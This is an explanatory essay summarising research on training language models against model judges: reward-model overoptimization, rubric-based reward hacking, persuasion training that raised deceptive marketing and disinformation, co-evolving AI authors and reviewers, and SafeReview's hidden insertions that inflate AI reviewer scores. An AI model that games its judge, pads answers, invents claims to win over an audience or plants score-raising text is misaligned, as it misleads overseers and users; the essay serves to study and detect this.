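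A common method is reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 16 answers per prompt. The training program compares each score with the average for that prompt. It then adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make above-average answers slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. It repeats this with other prompts, often for hundreds of steps.

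A model trained against a judge can learn what the judge favors even if nobody works out why an answer scored well. If answers that open with a summary tend to score well, the model will open more of its answers that way on every topic, because the same weights produce them all.

The generator also gets far more feedback than a person could. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), 20 simulated customers each chose between two sales pitches for 1,024 products, for a total of 20,480 verdicts. An applicant who sent one application a day and always got a reply would need 56 years to collect that many. Training can therefore show within days what applicants and authors might learn over years, if at all.

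### The true score peaks and the judge's keeps rising

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training against a model judge goes on too long. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large model's scores as correct. They had that model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller judges to predict its choices. They then trained generators against the smaller judges and checked the results with the large model.

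They measured how far training had moved a generator from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is to write the answer than the starting model was. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gain in the true score was

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets how fast the true score rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly the judge's errors then lower it. Suppose *α* is 0.6, *β* is 0.2, and the score the judge gives rises by 0.7 for each unit of distance.

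| Distance *d* | Judge's score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 5.2 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 0.02 |

The true score peaks at a distance of about 7.4, but a developer who sees only the judge's score has no reason to stop there. By a distance of 20, the judge's score has almost tripled and the gain in the true score has nearly vanished.

Luck, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's "regressional" mechanism, can explain why the true score rises more slowly than the judge's score from the start, but not why the true score later falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the generator writing text unlike the judge's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

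Larger judges were harder to exploit, as were judges trained on more comparisons. A larger generator didn't exploit the judge any more than a smaller one, though the researchers tried only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods that have no separate judge and learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

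More data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the judge and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 10,000 to 100 million, doubles log *M* and so raises the limit on the gain by only about 41 percent. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth. As in the 2022 study, that truth was itself a model, so these results leave out any gap between its scores and what people want.

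### Judges with a checklist

Developers now often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric looks harder to exploit than a single overall score because people can read what earns points.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model to answer medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted the judge's decision on a criterion as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

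With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't trend upwards. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

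The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was marking a criterion as met when the answer covered only some of its parts. For example, a judge might accept an answer that gives only a drug's dose when the criterion requires the dose and a warning.

Accurate marking wasn't enough, because the rubrics left things out. Even when a model had been trained with the strong judge, models grading by the rubric rated its answers above the untrained model's, but models judging overall quality rated them below. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this is because many criteria reward including particular content. An extra sentence might earn a point, and it loses none for being wrong or irrelevant unless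 another criterion covers that. A funder that had a model check proposals against a list of required elements would give applicants the same reason to pad.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found a rise and fall like the one in the 2022 study. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and had slipped to about 28 percent by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell much further, from 67.5 to about 46 percent.

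A judge that was only stricter would give lower scores throughout, so strictness can't explain why one curve fell as the other rose. Claude could still have misjudged only the later answers, but those answers had also become more alike and more formulaic, which is what exploiting a fixed rubric would produce.

The proposed remedy is to ignore a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick works every time. In science, this raised Claude's average score by up to 7 points late in training. It slowed the decline, but both versions still finished near 53 percent, well below their peaks.

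Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes leaving some out at random less effective. If three criteria cover much the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Leaving out similar criteria as a group raises the chance to one in two, and it improved the results further. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

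### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou tested whether a model that learns to win over an audience also learns to mislead it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to sell electronics, campaign for political candidates and post about news articles. The models worked from real product descriptions, biographies and articles, with instructions to stay truthful. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 personas who each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had said about the messages.

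GPT-4o then compared messages about new items with the source material and flagged problems. According to the abstract, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

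Some of these pairs combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3 percent, for example, comes from a version of Llama whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 percent. The gains are also percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model. This table keeps to text feedback and matches each gain with the same model's false claims:

| Task and model | Contests won | False claims before training | False claims after |
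|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 percent | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 percent | 5.7 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 percent | 5.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 percent | 1.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 percent | 7.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

Each test covered 1,024 items, so Qwen's increase on the sales test amounts to about four more messages with false claims and could easily be chance. Its increase on social media, from about 17 messages to 49, is much too large to be chance. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. But GPT-4o checked both models for five kinds of harm, and nine of the ten combinations got worse, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

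The results depend partly on the audience. When El and Zou built the personas from attributes such as age and income, the trained models still won over the audience, and training still increased misrepresentation and populism. On average, though, training didn't increase election disinformation, and it slightly reduced encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The simulated customers were a good guide to people's first impressions. In 925 comparisons, real people chose the trained Llama's pitch 56.2 percent of the time, almost the same as in the simulation. But the simulation gave customers no chance to find out that a claim was false. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so inventing a detail carried no risk, whereas a real buyer could return the case and leave a bad review.

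All 20 personas also came from GPT-4o-mini, so the generator may partly have learned to produce the kind of writing that model rates highly. El and Zou point out that this would matter less if AI assistants did the shopping, because the real audience would then be a model.

### Updating the judge along with the generator

If a judge fails on text unlike its training data, developers can keep retraining it on the generator's latest output. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this could help. In the example above, going a distance of 12 against one judge leaves a true gain of 1.2. Covering the same distance in four stages of 3, with a freshly trained judge for each, would give 4.6, because each judge has to be right only about text close to what it has just seen. The calculation assumes that every new judge learns from fresh, truthful labels, and the researchers didn't test it.

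Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system that improves AI authors and AI reviewers together. It rewrites their code and instructions but doesn't change the weights of the underlying models. For a set period, one fixed reviewer judges all the papers. Meanwhile, the system develops other reviewers and tests them on papers with known accept or reject decisions. A new reviewer replaces the current one only if it does better on this test, and the system then discards the old reviewer's scores.

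The system also collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted, and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. This step was meant to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer developed without it accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones, while the corrected reviewer accepted both at about the same rate.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the papers by the best AI author from this system, compared with 21.8 percent for the best one from a search with a fixed reviewer. This system had used five times as much computation, but its best author still reached 38.8 percent when computation was roughly equal. One of the four reviewers came from this system, and excluding that reviewer would change the acceptance rates to about 44 and 26 percent. No person read the papers, so they may have become more likely to pass AI review without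 containing better research.

The coding results are more convincing because automated tests checked the programs. Adding a reviewer that improved alongside the programmer raised the pass rate from 75.0 to 82.1 percent.

For papers, the known decisions are the only check on the reviewers' accuracy, and Iacob and colleagues warn that reviewers could drift if these labels are noisy or biased. Conference decisions are noisy, as the NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed. The authors' papers could also come to look less like the labelled ones, so a reviewer could keep its test score while misjudging the new papers. The collection of AI-written papers partly addresses this, but it treats each one as a mistake by the old reviewer. If some deserved acceptance, later reviewers are learning to reject good work.

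In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer model to resist hidden requests for a higher score. In each round, an attacking model learns to write insertions that raise the reviewer's rating. The reviewer then learns to prefer the review it gave the clean paper over the one it gave the altered version. The next attacker trains against this improved reviewer.

The original reviewer accepted 30 percent of reject-worthy papers, and attacks by one small model raised that share to 48 percent. With SafeReview, the share under attack was 38 percent, so the defence undid a little over half of the increase. The defended reviewer's scores also matched human scores slightly better than the original reviewer's did, even on papers that had not been attacked.

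However, the reviewer is trained to match its own earlier rating of the clean paper, even if that rating was wrong. A reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would meet this goal perfectly, and only the later comparison with human scores would reveal the problem. The method also offers no obvious protection against an author who oversells weak results in the main text, because the "clean" paper already contains the overselling.

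Two models that learned only from each other could drift much further. Suppose the judge learns from the current generator's best-scoring papers as examples of good work, and the generator then trains against that judge. If confident prose scores a little higher at the start, it fills the next set of examples, and the judge scores it even higher. The two models' agreement could keep improving while the research got worse. The judge would then be performatively stable, meaning that it fits the data its own use produced. New labels from outside the loop can prevent this, but only if they cover what the generator is writing now.

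### What applicants and authors can copy

A person writing for a model judge learns much more slowly than a model trained against one. Suppose one style of résumé gets interviews 5 percent of the time and another 7 percent. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 2,200 applications in each style. No applicant sends that many, but a résumé service could do it if 4,400 customers each reported the result of one application. The service would then be doing the training program's job, and everyone who used it would benefit from what it learned.

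Applicants and authors can also practise on a model of their own. Xin and colleagues trained their attackers only against an open reviewer, but the attackers' insertions also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating from 5.3 to 7.5 and GPT-5.4's from 5.6 to 6.2. Ordinary rewriting transferred less well in the earlier experiments, especially between models from different companies.

Generating many drafts and keeping the best applies weaker pressure than training. For the best of *n* drafts, the divergence from the model's usual writing is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The distance *d*, which is the square root of this divergence, is about 1.2 for the best of 10 drafts and 2.4 for the best of 1,000, so using a hundred times as many drafts only doubles it. Gao and colleagues caution against comparing these distances with those from reinforcement learning. Still, someone who only picks among drafts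 stays fairly close to what the chatbot would have written without selection. Repeated editing can go further, although ten rounds raised scores only slightly in Hatzel and colleagues' loop.

Lying is also riskier for people. An applicant who invents a qualification may have to discuss it in an interview, while a generator in training is penalized only if the judge detects the lie. The training results are therefore a better guide to how applicants might learn to present themselves than to how many will lie.

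Institutions are less able than the researchers to notice a decline in quality. Wang and colleagues warn that tests on a fixed set of papers can overstate how reliable an AI reviewer will be once authors can observe it, query it and adapt. Yang, Guo and colleagues saw the true score fall only because they had a second judge that the generator never trained against. That judge cost about 20 times as much per word, so they used it only for occasional checks. An employer or conference could do the same by having experts regularly score a random sample of submissions without seeing the model's scores. If the model's average kept rising while the experts' average fell, submitters would probably be learning to raise the model's scores without improving their work.
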